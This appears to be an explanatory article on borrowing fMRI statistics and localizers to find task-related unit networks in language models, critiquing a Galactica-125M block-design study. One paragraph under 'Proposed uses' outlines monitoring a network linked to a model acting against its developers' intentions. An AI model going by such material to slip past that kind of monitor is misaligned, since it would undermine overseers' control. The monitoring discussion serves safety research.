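# Functional neuroimaging methods for locating task-related networks inside large language models

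## How brain imaging finds task regions, and what can be recorded inside a language model

Functional neuroimaging measures which parts of a person's brain change their activity during a task. In a typical study using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), the most widely used technique, researchers alternate periods of a task with periods of a control condition and fit a statistical model to the signal at each point in the brain. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, also has parts whose activity varies with its input. Each part outputs numbers as the model turns a prompt into an answer, and software can record them. Since 2023, researchers have analysed these recordings with the experimental designs and statistics of fMRI, hoping to find the parts of a model that respond to language, to demanding problems or to stories about other people's beliefs.

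A functional network is a group of brain locations or model parts that respond alike. The term does not imply that the group causes anything.

### What the scanner measures

An fMRI scanner divides the brain into small boxes, called voxels, and records one number per voxel in each image, rather than the activity of individual neurons. In a typical setup described in *The Statistical Analysis of fMRI Data* (Lindquist, 2008), a voxel measures about 3 × 3 × 5 mm, an image contains 64 × 64 × 30 voxels (122,880 in all), and the scanner takes roughly two seconds per image. An experiment collects between 100 and 2,000 images of each participant, which produces roughly 100,000 time series, many of them containing only background.

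The number in each voxel depends on how much oxygen the blood there carries. Haemoglobin weakens the magnetic resonance signal only when it has given up its oxygen. When neurons in a region become more active, blood flow increases and supplies more oxygen than they use, so the concentration of deoxygenated haemoglobin falls and the signal rises. This blood-oxygenation-level-dependent (BOLD) signal is an indirect measure of neural activity.

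The BOLD signal also lags behind neural activity. It starts to rise about two seconds after the activity begins, peaks five to eight seconds after the activity peaks, and then falls below its starting level for around ten seconds. This delayed, spread-out curve is called the haemodynamic response. Because neurons work on a scale of tens of milliseconds, much of the detail about their timing is lost.

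To predict the signal of a voxel that responds to the task, analysts take a stimulus function v(t), equal to 1 while the task is on and 0 while it is off, and convolve it with the haemodynamic response h(t):

x(t) = (v ∗ h)(t)

Convolution places a copy of the response curve at every moment when the task is on and adds the copies. Adding them assumes that the response to one event does not depend on the events before it. Lindquist cites evidence that this assumption holds reasonably well when events are at least five seconds apart but can fail badly when they are less than two seconds apart. The curve also varies between brain regions and people, though most analyses use a single standard shape.

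In a block design, the experimenter holds one condition for an extended stretch, switches to another, and repeats, as in the textbook case of finger tapping and rest. Long blocks let the responses to individual events add up, which makes the difference between conditions easier to detect. But blocks can't be too long, because people get tired and bored and the scanner's signal drifts slowly. With only one "on" stretch and one "off" stretch, that drift would look like an effect of the task. A major practical advantage of block designs is that they tolerate errors in the assumed haemodynamic curve, because the total response to a long block depends little on the curve's details. However, they give only vague information about which process within the block drove the response. Event-related designs, which present short events in random order, recover some of that information but usually lose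 some statistical power.

### The general linear model

Take one voxel and write its signal over T images as a column of T numbers, y. The general linear model (GLM) explains this column as a weighted sum of columns that the analyst knows in advance, plus error:

y = Xβ + ε

X is the design matrix, with one row per image and one column per explanatory variable. In an experiment with a task A and a control B, the first column holds the BOLD signal that the analyst predicts for A (the on-off sequence of A after convolution), the second holds the same for B, and a third holds a constant for the baseline. Further columns account for nuisance signals from slow drift, head movement, and sometimes heartbeat and breathing. The vector β holds one unknown weight per column, and ε is the part of the measured signal that the weighted columns don't explain. Conditions can also be coded differently. The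 example in *Building bridges between brain and behavior* has one column equal to 1 for every trial and another equal to 0.5 for hard trials and −0.5 for easy ones, so the second column's weight measures the difference between hard and easy.

Least squares gives the weights that minimise the squared error:

β̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

A contrast asks whether some combination of the weights differs from zero. For "A more than B", with the columns in the order above, the contrast vector is c = (1, −1, 0), and cᵀβ̂ is the estimated weight of A minus that of B. Dividing by its standard error produces a t statistic, which Lei, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Think Like the Brain?*, write out in full:

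t = cᵀβ̂ / √(σ̂² · cᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹c), where σ̂² = ‖y − Xβ̂‖² / (T − rank(X))

The numerator is the size of the difference. The denominator grows with the leftover noise σ̂² and shrinks as the number of images increases.

The formula is simpler without the haemodynamic delay and the nuisance columns. If the task is coded as 1 and the control as 0, next to a constant column, the weight on the task column is the mean signal during the task minus the mean during the control, and t is the statistic of an ordinary two-sample t test. If the difference is 3, the leftover noise has a standard deviation of 4, and there are 10 images per condition, then t = 3 / (4 × √(1/10 + 1/10)) ≈ 1.7. With 40 images per condition, t is about 3.4. A language model has no blood flow, so its parts can be analysed using this simple form.

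The second figure is correct only if the errors in the 40 images are independent of one another. fMRI noise violates this assumption. Heartbeat and breathing, which are too fast for the scanner to sample properly, leave successive errors correlated. The 40 images then carry less information than 40 independent observations would, and t is typically too large. Lindquist's remedy is to model each error as depending on the two before it. Another remedy, described in *Evaluation of Second-Level Inference in fMRI Analysis*, is to "whiten" the data by transforming y and X so that the remaining errors are uncorrelated. Neighbouring words in a text also depend on one another, so the plain formula is risky for language models too.

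The GLM is rigid even in brain imaging. Lindquist warns that a slightly wrong stimulus function or response curve can remove much of the statistical power and raise the false positive rate above its nominal level, and that the vast majority of studies never check the fit.

### Why so many tests need correction

The analyst fits the same model to each voxel separately and colours in the voxels whose t statistic passes a threshold. This can mean 100,000 tests. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, a brain with no response would show about 5,000 "active" voxels.

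Some corrections control the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive anywhere in the map. The crudest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, here giving 0.05 / 100,000, or five in ten million. This is stricter than necessary when neighbouring voxels behave alike. Random field theory, the standard method in fMRI when Lindquist wrote, estimates how smooth the map is and calculates how many clusters would exceed a given threshold by chance, though Lindquist still considers it conservative.

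Other corrections control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the voxels declared active. In the usual procedure, from Benjamini and Hochberg, the analyst sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most kq/m, and declares the voxels with the first k values active. With q = 0.05, the analyst tolerates a false share of about five per cent but detects more active voxels. Lindquist objects that the procedure, as fMRI researchers commonly use it, treats the tests as independent, although neighbouring voxels tend to have similar p-values.

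### Functional localizers

To combine results from individual brains, the traditional method warps every brain onto a common template and tests whether the same location responds across the group. Fedorenko, Hsieh and colleagues (2010), in *New Method for fMRI Investigations of Language*, argued that this blurs the regions it is meant to reveal, because the same function sits in slightly different places in different people's brains.

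Participants read sentences or lists of pronounceable nonwords in separate 24-second blocks of five items. A sentence might be "the dog chased the cat all day long", and a nonword list might begin "boker desh he the driles". Both tasks involve reading letters and sounding them out, so subtracting the nonword response from the sentence response should leave the processing of word meaning and sentence structure. Sentences are also more interesting than nonwords and might hold attention better, so a second experiment added a memory test that was harder for the nonwords. If attention explained the result, the nonwords should now have produced the stronger response, but the activations looked similar to before.

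The response is stable within each person but poorly aligned across people. In these two experiments, no voxel anywhere in the brain responded significantly in more than 18 of the 25 participants. Within the areas of interest, the voxel-by-voxel patterns from the two halves of a person's data correlated at 0.52, while patterns from different people correlated at 0.10.

Fedorenko and colleagues overlaid the individual maps, divided the overlap into 180 areas, and kept the 16 in which at least 20 of the 25 people had some activation. Within each area, they selected each person's own responsive voxels. Thirteen of the 16 areas passed further checks on data not used to choose the voxels, on a new group of people, and on spoken instead of written material, though three of the thirteen passed one check only marginally. The separate data are essential because voxels chosen for their high response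 will show a high response in the same data partly through luck.

A functional localizer is a short standard contrast that identifies a network in each individual by its responses. Researchers then test the chosen voxels on new questions. The original language localizer needed 15 to 20 minutes of scanning, and *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network* describes a newer version that needs less than four.

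Later practice has also moved away from significance thresholds. *Linguistic inputs must be syntactically parsable to fully engage the language network* used the 10 per cent of voxels with the highest t values inside each broad area, and *Left-Hemisphere Cortical Language Regions Respond Equally to Observed Dialogue and Monologue* used the top 100 voxels. Selecting a fixed share or number of voxels makes results comparable across people, but it always returns a region, even from pure noise, so held-out data must confirm that the region's response is real.

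More than one laboratory has found evidence for defining regions separately in each person. Kube, Thomas and colleagues (2025) scanned 24 volunteers on two days with a German version of a language task and reported in *Subject-specific Functional ROIs Enhance Reliability in Language FMRI* that subject-specific regions improved reliability.

The multiple demand network responds to many kinds of mental effort, and researchers associate it with working memory and cognitive control. Its localizer contrasts a hard task with an easy one. *The cerebellum specializes for language* used a version in which participants watched four flashes on a 3 × 4 grid and then chose which of two sets of locations they had just seen. Each flash showed two locations in the hard condition and one in the easy condition, so participants had to remember eight or four in total. The hard condition activates frontal and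 parietal regions on both sides of the brain more than the easy condition does. Other pairs of harder and easier tasks give similar results, which suggests that the grid task does not pick out spatial memory alone.

A good control condition was hard to find for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe and want. Earlier studies had concluded that a region at the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes was not specific to theory of mind, because it responded to stories about true beliefs as well as false ones. Saxe and Kanwisher (2003), in *People thinking about thinking people*, pointed out that this does not follow, because a story about a true belief also invites reasoning about a mind. They first used stories about hidden physical processes, such as melting or rusting, as the control. But false-belief stories, unlike these, also require the reader to keep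 track of a representation that is wrong. Their second experiment therefore used "false photograph" stories, in which a photograph or map, rather than a person, misrepresents the world.

The junction region still responded more to false beliefs, on both sides of the brain. Participants answered questions about the photographs slightly more slowly (2.8 seconds against 2.6), so the stronger response to belief stories was probably not due to difficulty. Physical descriptions of people produced no more response than descriptions of objects, so the presence of a person was not enough to explain it either. Seven people took part in both experiments. In the voxels selected for each of them in the first experiment, the signal rose by 1.6 per cent for false beliefs and 0.7 per cent for false photographs.

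Comparing brain responses to stories about false beliefs and stories about false photographs became the standard theory of mind localizer. Koster-Hale and Saxe (2013), in a chapter of *Understanding Other Minds*, show the average response of 63 people to this contrast. The regions include the temporoparietal junction on both sides, the medial prefrontal cortex, the precuneus and parts of the superior temporal sulcus. Saxe (2009), in *Theory of mind neural basis*, an entry in the *Encyclopedia of Consciousness*, treats it as an open question whether this "ToM network" is a distinct system for thinking about minds.

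The evidence that the language network is separate is firmer. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies in which the network responds reliably to sentences but not to arithmetic, logic, computer code or thinking about other people's mental states. The paper also reports that some people who have lost nearly all their language to brain damage can still play chess and do sums, which scanning alone could not have shown.

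### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models use an architecture called the transformer. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In the first stage of training, the model predicts each token from the tokens before it, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the prediction error.

The model begins by looking up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. This vector is the start of the token's residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. A typical layer makes two additions. Leaving out some rescaling steps, and writing x for the vector that enters the layer:

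a = x + Attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

x′ = a + MLP(a)

Attention is the only step that moves information between tokens. For each token the model scores how relevant each earlier token is, turns the scores into weights, and adds a weighted mixture of information from those tokens. Models of the GPT type can attend only to the current token and earlier ones, never to later ones. The MLP, or feed-forward part, then works on each token separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length:

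m = g(W₁a + b₁), MLP(a) = W₂m + b₂

Each coordinate of m is an MLP neuron. An activation is the number that a part of the network outputs while processing a given token, and a unit is one coordinate of a recorded layer output. GPT-2 XL, an older model that researchers still use widely, has 48 layers, a residual stream of 1,600 numbers and 6,400 MLP neurons per layer. Recording the residual stream after each layer gives 76,800 units, and recording the MLP neurons gives 307,200. Testing every unit therefore raises the same problem of multiple tests as in brain imaging.

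After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final token into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. To generate text, the software picks one token, appends it to the input and runs the model again. The input therefore includes the model's own earlier output when it generates an answer, but not when it processes a fixed text.

Researchers record activations with hooks, which are short functions attached to chosen parts of the model. Whenever one of those parts finishes its calculation, the software passes the output to the hook, which stores a copy. The stored copies form a table with one row per token and one column per unit, the same layout as an fMRI data set with one row per image and one column per voxel. A hook can also change the output before the model continues, which is how researchers disable units.

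The recorded values are exactly those the model computes with, unaffected by blood flow, delay, scanner drift or head movement, and the same text produces the same values again apart from rounding. In fMRI, much of the error term ε is noise from the body and the scanner, which repeating a stimulus helps to average away, whereas in a model ε reflects everything about the text that the design matrix leaves out, such as topic, word frequency and position in the passage. Because repeating a text reproduces the same values, only new texts add information.

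Even with exact recording, researchers must choose which outputs count as units and how to reduce the many tokens of a sentence to one value per unit, for instance by taking the last token, an average or a sum. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, found that even in an untrained GPT-2 XL, the first MLP shifts values slightly upward on average, so a sum over tokens grows with the number of tokens. Contrasting long sentences with short ones using sums will therefore identify units as responsive because of the difference in length.

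The table sets the terms of the two fields side by side.

| In fMRI | In a language model | Status of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Voxel | Unit | Open to dispute |
| BOLD signal | Activation | Indirect measure against exact value |
| One image (scan) | One token, or one whole prompt | Open to dispute, above all for tokens |
| Task and control blocks | Task and control texts | Close |
| Haemodynamic response | None | No counterpart |
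| Participant | One trained model | Open to dispute |

A 2023 experiment on the language model Galactica borrowed the block design in this way, and later studies have mostly borrowed the localizers.

A larger body of research uses a language model's activations to predict the fMRI scans of people who read or hear the same text. In these studies, the activations are the predictors (X) in the GLM instead of the data being predicted (y). Lei and colleagues took scans of Mandarin speakers listening to *The Little Prince* and predicted the response to each sentence from the layers of 14 models, using ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large weights. The middle layers usually predicted best. The resulting "brain score" measures how closely a model resembles a brain. A localizer study of a model borrows only the method and needs no brain data, so brain scores have no direct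 bearing on it. The scores are also fragile. Feghhi and colleagues re-analysed a well-known data set in which earlier researchers had assigned sentences at random to training and test sets, so that neighbouring sentences from one passage could land in both. Under that split, a predictor that encoded only which scans were close together in time outperformed GPT-2 XL.

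## A block-design experiment on a small language model

*On Functional Activations in Deep Neural Networks* (Nencka, Muftuler and colleagues, November 2023) describes the most direct transfer of the fMRI procedure to a language model. To test whether an academic subject such as pathology activates its own consistent set of units, the researchers alternated prompts on one subject with prompts on miscellaneous subjects. They recorded the model's internal outputs for every token it generated, then fitted the on/off regression used for brain scans to each output separately. They present the work as a proof of concept.

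The paper argues that a model should be easier to study than a brain, because it has no haemodynamic response and because a unit, unlike a voxel, does not mix thousands of neurons with blood vessels and other tissue. It acknowledges in a parenthesis that attention may complicate this by making successive tokens correlate.

### Prompts, blocks and runs

The experiment used Galactica-125M, a small version of Meta's language model for science, with about 125 million parameters. The researchers chose it because it has few enough outputs for a single modest server to handle. According to the paper, it was two to three orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models of the time. A copy of its configuration file on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, lists 12 layers, a residual stream of 768 numbers, 3,072 MLP neurons per layer and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

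ChatGPT, running GPT-4, wrote most of the prompts. The researchers asked it for 100 short prompts on each of five fields: political science, medical imaging, palaeontology, archaeology and pathology. In each request, they listed subtopics (such as fossilisation, mass extinctions and the ancient environment for palaeontology) and told ChatGPT to use no word more than ten times in the set. That limit makes it harder for one recurring word to identify a field, though a hundred prompts on pathology will still share much of their vocabulary.

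For the controls, ChatGPT wrote six further sets of 100 prompts on any topics outside the five fields. A Python language-processing library supplied another 100 strings of random words. From this material the authors built seven experiments:

- five that each compared one field with its own set of random-topic prompts;
- one that compared random words with random-topic prompts;
- one that compared two sets of random-topic prompts with each other, where no systematic difference should appear.

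Each experiment alternated 11 "off" blocks with 10 "on" blocks. In each block, the model received a single prompt and generated up to ten tokens. The seven experiments were each done five times, with different prompts each time, for a total of 35 experiments. The paper calls each pass through the seven a run. It calls the fields "tasks", although the model simply continues a text in every condition.

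### What the hooks recorded

Hooks attached to every module of the model saved 259,744 numbers per generated token. The paper likens each connection in the network to an fMRI voxel, but the hooks saved the outputs of modules, and the strength of a connection is a fixed parameter that does not change with the prompt.

The paper does not break down the total, which is far larger than the model's 36,864 MLP neurons. The public code for this type of transformer, Hugging Face's *opt-1b3 / modeling_opt.py* (2022), explains the difference. Its large modules contain smaller ones. For example, each layer is a module that contains an attention module, which in turn contains four matrix multiplications. Placing one hook on every module that runs and reading a single token position gives the following count.

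| Recorded outputs | Calculation | Numbers per token |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the layers: nine vectors of 768 and two of 3,072 in each | 12 × (9 × 768 + 2 × 3,072) | 156,672 |
| Token vector, position vector, final rescaled vector, output of the whole stack of layers | 4 × 768 | 3,072 |
| Score of every vocabulary token as the next token, recorded twice | 2 × 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Total | | 259,744 |

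An exact match to six digits is very unlikely to be a coincidence, and it suggests answers to two questions that the paper leaves open. First, the researchers probably saved one position per generated token, presumably the latest. If so, the first recording in each block belongs to the last token of the prompt, and the rest belong to tokens the model generated. Second, they very probably counted some numbers twice, because a module and its last component each have a hook, even when the module only passes on that component's output. The duplicates are the 50,000 vocabulary scores, the attention output of each layer and the final rescaled vector. These total 59,984 numbers, which leaves 199,760 distinct ones.

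Double counting does little harm to the individual tests, because a copy gives the same result as its original, but it inflates the counts of active units and makes the correction for multiple tests slightly stricter than necessary. The vocabulary scores are a more serious problem. They make up 38 per cent of the recorded numbers, and each measures how strongly the model favours a particular next token. A model that is continuing a prompt about pathology will presumably raise its scores for words such as "biopsy" and "tissue", however it is organised inside. Some of what the paper counts as a functional network for pathology may therefore be a list of pathology words. The paper reports how many units were active but not where they were in the model, so the size of that share is unknown.

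A smaller group of units, the 768 in the position vector, has a similar weakness because its values depend only on a token's position in the text. If the prompts on one field were systematically longer than their controls, some of these units could pass the test because of length alone. The paper does not report matching the prompts for length.

### A regression that compares two means

Each unit in each experiment had its own regression with two columns, a constant for the baseline and a variable equal to 0 in "off" blocks and 1 in "on" blocks. The regressions included no haemodynamic curve or nuisance columns. The 35 experiments required about nine million regressions in total. They were fitted with the GLM function of statsmodels, a statistics package for Python. GLM here stands for "generalized linear model", a broader family than the general linear model of fMRI, but with the default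 Gaussian setting the function estimates the same weights.

That such a regression amounts to a two-sample t test follows in a few lines. Write yᵢ for the unit's activation at token i and xᵢ for the on/off variable, and let n₀ and n₁ be the numbers of "off" and "on" tokens. Least squares looks for the β₀ and β₁ that minimise the total squared error, which splits into one sum for each condition:

Σ (yᵢ − β₀ − β₁xᵢ)² = Σ_off (yᵢ − β₀)² + Σ_on (yᵢ − β₀ − β₁)²

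The "off" sum is smallest when β₀ is the mean of the "off" activations. The "on" sum is smallest when β₀ + β₁ is the mean of the "on" activations. Both conditions can hold at once, so the solution is

β̂₀ = ȳ_off, β̂₁ = ȳ_on − ȳ_off

The standard error follows from the matrix XᵀX, whose rows here are (n₀ + n₁, n₁) and (n₁, n₁). Its determinant is n₀n₁, and the entry of its inverse that belongs to β₁ is (n₀ + n₁) / (n₀n₁), or 1/n₀ + 1/n₁. The test statistic is therefore

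t = (ȳ_on − ȳ_off) / (σ̂ √(1/n₀ + 1/n₁))

Here σ̂² is the sum of the activations' squared deviations from their own condition's mean, divided by n₀ + n₁ − 2. The statistic is the ordinary two-sample t with a pooled variance. This equivalence is well known in brain imaging. BrainVoyager's *The General Linear Model (GLM)*, a manual page for an fMRI analysis program, treats the t test of two means as the special case in which the explanatory variable has levels such as "stimulus off" and "stimulus on".

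These formulas don't depend on the order of the tokens, because a sum is the same in any order. Suppose a unit has activations of 2, 3 and 4 in three "off" tokens and 5 and 6 in two "on" tokens. The estimated effect is 5.5 − 3 = 2.5 whether the conditions alternate or all the "off" tokens come first. In the Galactica experiment, every β̂₁ and every t would stay the same if one put the eleven "off" blocks before the ten "on" blocks, or shuffled all the tokens individually along with their labels.

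The order of the prompts should not affect the activations themselves either. According to the paper, each prompt went to the model in a separate call, so no text carried over from one block to the next. In fMRI, alternating blocks guards against scanner drift, which a model does not have. The "block design" therefore adds nothing to the analysis, which in effect compares ten prompts on one subject with eleven prompts on others.

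### How strict the threshold is

A unit counted as active if it passed "a Bonferroni corrected p=0.0001 threshold". This probably means that 0.0001 is the family-wise level for all the units in an experiment, which would make the level for a single unit 0.0001 / 259,744, or about 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁰. If 0.0001 is instead the level for each unit, about 26 units would pass by chance in every experiment.

If every block reached its limit of ten tokens, an experiment had 110 "off" tokens and 100 "on" tokens. On the stricter reading, a two-sided test then needs a statistic of about 6.3 if the software uses the normal distribution, or about 6.6 if it uses the t distribution with 208 degrees of freedom. The normal distribution is more likely, because the statsmodels GLM function uses it unless the user switches to t, according to a reply to Vazirizade's (2021) mailing-list question, *why statsmodels OLS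 uses t-test but GLM uses z-test for confidence interval*.

With 210 tokens, a statistic of 6.3 corresponds to a moderate difference. Multiplying it by √(1/110 + 1/100) shows that the two means are about 0.87 standard deviations apart. The on/off variable then explains only about 16 per cent of the variation in the unit's activation, so a unit can count as active for pathology while most of its variation comes from something else. This is consistent with the paper's example of an active unit, which the paper describes as having blocks that are plain even to a casual observer and a signal that varies clearly from token to token.

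The calculation also assumes that the 210 tokens are independent observations. However, up to ten tokens continue each prompt, and the fit doesn't account for this, so the actual false positive rate may be well above the nominal one.

### Overlap and repeatability

Within a single run, Nencka and colleagues found that each field had its own set of active units, with only a little overlap between sets. The largest overlap was between the two medical fields, medical imaging and pathology. Palaeontology and archaeology also shared more units than unrelated pairs such as political science and palaeontology. The sets differed considerably in size, which they take as a sign that the representations of some subjects are spread over more units than others.

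The pattern of overlaps makes sense, since neighbouring subjects should share both concepts and words, but it doesn't show which of the two the units respond to. Prompts on medical imaging and on pathology will both mention cancer, diagnosis and tissue, and units that respond to those words would produce the same overlap as units that represent medicine more abstractly.

To test repeatability, the authors compared the active units for one field across runs. These sets overlapped much more than the sets for different fields did within one run. The authors attribute the remaining differences between runs to the change of prompts. They describe the gap in overlap as large, but they base both comparisons on Venn diagrams and did not formally test the gap.

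The repeatability shows that many units respond to something the prompts of one field have in common. The obvious candidate is the subject, but all the prompts on a field came from a single request to ChatGPT, so the fifty or so used in the five runs may also share a typical length, style or way of opening. A second set of prompts from another source, such as textbook headings or students' questions, would have separated the effect of the subject from that of these other features.

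The two control experiments produced few active units, which the paper describes as unsurprising. This is expected for the comparison of two random-topic sets, because even one active unit should be rare at a family-wise level of 0.0001. The result for random words is more surprising. A string of random words has no grammar, while the prompts in the "off" blocks are coherent text, and the language localizer used in brain imaging relies on a similar difference between sentences and lists of nonwords. Yet no unit was consistently active in this experiment either. One possible reason is that the hooks recorded mostly the model's own continuation and hardly any of the prompt. If Galactica soon returned to ordinary prose after a string of random words, most of the recorded tokens would have looked alike in the two conditions. Another possible reason is that random strings differ so much from one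 another that they have no consistent effect on any unit. The paper does not show what the model generated, so it is hard to choose between these explanations.

### Identifying the field of a held-out run

In the last analysis, the authors tried to work backwards from active units to the subject. They set one of the five runs aside. From the other four they built a template for each experiment, made up of the units that were active in at least three of the four. They then computed the active units of each experiment in the held-out run and scored them against each template. With A for the set of active units and F for the template, the score is the share of the template that is active:

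score = |A ∩ F| / |F|

Each field's experiment scored highest on that field's own template, so assigning each experiment to its highest-scoring template identifies all five fields correctly. The paper also considers a fixed rule, under which a field counts as present if at least 70 per cent of its template is active. This worked for medical imaging, palaeontology, archaeology and pathology, but not for political science. The paper describes the 70 per cent figure as arbitrary, and it was chosen after the scores were known. The score also ignores active units outside the template, so an experiment in which many units pass the threshold will tend to score well on every template, which makes any fixed cut-off unreliable.

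Neither control experiment yielded a unit that was active in three of four runs, so their templates were empty and their scores undefined. The highest-score rule therefore has no "none of these" option and could not identify the random material.

The success is based on five decisions in one run. Guessing at random among five fields would get all five right about once in 3,125 attempts, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But five decisions are too few to give a good estimate of how often the method would fail. If the decisions are treated as independent, a method with a true accuracy of 55 per cent would get all five right about one time in twenty. Holding out each run in turn would have given 25 decisions from the same data.

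Each decision also drew on a whole experiment, with ten prompts on the field and eleven controls, which made the problem much easier than recognising the subject of one prompt. The study defines a unit as "active" based on a difference between two groups of tokens, so the definition doesn't apply to a single token or answer. The paper also doesn't compare its method with a simpler one. A program that counted words in the prompts would probably identify the fields just as well, without access to the inside of the model.

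### What the paper leaves out

The paper doesn't state the decoding settings, which determine whether the software always picks the token with the highest score or draws one at random. This omission matters more here than in a study of fixed texts, because most of the data comes from the model's output. The paper also doesn't give the actual number of tokens per block, so 210 is only an upper limit.

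The experiment included no ablations, so it did not test whether disabling the units of the pathology network makes Galactica write worse about pathology. The results show which unit outputs differ between topics, but they don't establish whether the model needs those outputs to write about those topics.

### Proposed uses

The paper suggests several applications but tests none of them. The one it links most directly to safety is monitoring. If researchers found a network that is active when a model behaves against its developers' intentions, software could monitor that network while the model generates an answer and, if the network became active, censor the answer or start again with a different random seed. This would require a definition of "active" that works on one answer at a time, and evidence that the network is active in new cases of bad behaviour and inactive otherwise.

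A related proposal is to target recurring failures. Developers could build a block design from prompts that trigger a failure and prompts that do not, locate the units whose activity differs between the two, and adjust only the associated connections in further training. But many connections feed into each unit, so developers would still have to decide which ones to change. The units that differ during a failure may also be a consequence of it rather than its cause.

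The paper compares its third idea, pruning, with brain lesions, which can remove one ability and spare others. A developer who needs a model for a single task could delete everything outside the relevant network and keep a smaller model that still performs that task. Researchers have since tested a version of this idea with networks they found by a different method.

They also propose labelling the tokens the model produces instead of the prompts it receives. This might find other networks and be more useful for steering the output. They also suggest adapting feature visualization, which searches for the input that most excites a chosen neuron, to find inputs that excite a whole network.

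The paper contrasts its approach with training a second neural network to find interpretable patterns in the first, as researchers at the AI company Anthropic had just done. It argues that this replaces "one opaque box with another", whereas anyone can read a regression weight. It acknowledges that its own approach needs more computing and storage, but sees no theoretical obstacle to larger models, since each unit has its own regression and many computers could share the work.

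As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the experiment or a version of it on a larger model. Later studies kept the comparison with brain imaging but dropped the on/off regression. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) also looks for functional networks. *FNF* (2026) treats the outputs of each transformer layer as if they were fMRI signals, but separates them by independent component analysis, which needs no task labels. *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models* (2026) also treats each generated token as one time point. It records 128 units over 256 tokens and prepares the recordings with standard procedures from electroencephalography (EEG), which measures the brain's electrical activity from the scalp.

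## Why tokens are not ordinary time points

Activations resemble a clean time series in some respects. In fMRI, the haemodynamic response to a single brief stimulus lasts about 25 seconds, according to Adolf, Weston and colleagues (2014), in *Increasing the reliability of data analysis of functional magnetic resonance imaging*. A scanner that takes an image every two seconds records a dozen images containing traces of it. A language model has no such lag, and its units do not average over thousands of cells as voxels do. Nencka and colleagues note that the lack of averaging also leaves more numbers to analyse.

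Tokens are not necessarily better time points than brain images. Blood flow causes trouble in a statistical test largely because it makes successive measurements resemble one another. Successive tokens also resemble one another, because they belong to the same sentence, concern the same subject and draw on the same earlier tokens through attention.

In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) measured this resemblance in two language models. They calculated how much of a token's activation vector they could reproduce as a weighted combination of the vectors of earlier tokens. With 500 tokens of context, they could account for up to 80 per cent of the variance. This result rules out treating tokens as independent draws, but it doesn't measure how strongly two tokens correlate in a single unit, because a combination of 500 vectors is flexible enough to fit even unrelated data to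 some extent.

### The prompt as the unit of replication

Pseudoreplication is the error of counting dependent measurements as independent. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, gives the example of ten rats in two groups, with each rat tested on three days. A t test on all 30 measurements has 28 degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of independent pieces of information left for estimating the noise), so t = 2.1 gives p = 0.045. But there are only ten rats, so the test should have eight degrees of freedom, and the same t gives p = 0.069.

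Lazic defines the experimental unit as the smallest thing a researcher can assign to a condition separately. In the Galactica experiment, each prompt was either "on" or "off", and all of its tokens shared that label, so a researcher could not have moved a single token of a pathology prompt into the control condition. The experiment therefore had 21 experimental units, although its regressions treated up to 210 tokens as independent.

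How much this matters depends on how similar the tokens of one prompt are. Let r be the correlation between two activations of the same unit within the same prompt. Statisticians call this the intraclass correlation, and it equals the share of the total variance that lies between prompts:

r = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

Suppose each prompt supplies m tokens and each activation has variance σ². The variance of their sum contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to rσ²:

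Var(sum) = mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ²

Dividing by m² gives the variance of the prompt's mean:

Var(mean) = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)r]

Independent tokens would give σ²/m. The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Medical researchers use it to calculate how many more patients a trial needs when they assign groups of patients, rather than individuals, to treatments. *Statistical Considerations for the Design and Analysis of Pragmatic Trials* notes that the formula assumes all groups are the same size.

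In an invented example with m = 10 tokens per prompt and r = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The true standard error is √3.7 ≈ 1.92 times the regression's estimate, so a statistic of 6.6 falls to about 3.4. A value of 6.6 would just have passed the threshold in the Galactica experiment if the software used the t distribution. With the 19 degrees of freedom that 21 prompts allow, 3.4 corresponds to p ≈ 0.003, whereas the threshold for a single unit was probably about 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁰. Among 259,744 units that did not respond to the subject, several hundred would reach p = 0.003 by chance.

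The same calculation for other values of r shows how quickly the evidence shrinks.

| Correlation within a prompt (r) | Design effect | Independent tokens to which 210 are equivalent | A statistic of 6.6 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 210 | 6.6 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 111 | 4.8 |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 57 | 3.4 |
| 0.6 | 6.4 | 33 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 21 | 2.1 |

In the last row, all ten tokens of a prompt carry the same information, so the effective number of observations equals the number of prompts. Nencka and colleagues did not estimate r for Galactica, and r surely differs from unit to unit.

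Recording more tokens per prompt adds little independent information. If each of the 21 prompts supplied 100 tokens instead of 10 and r stayed at 0.3, the design effect would rise to 30.7, and the 2,100 tokens would be equivalent to 68 independent ones, compared with 57 for the original 210. Even with longer continuations, the equivalent number could never exceed 70. fMRI researchers face a similar limit when they scan faster. Corbin, Todd and colleagues (2018) point out in *Accurate modeling of temporal correlations in rapidly sampled fMRI time series* that correlations between images limit how much sensitivity the additional images provide.

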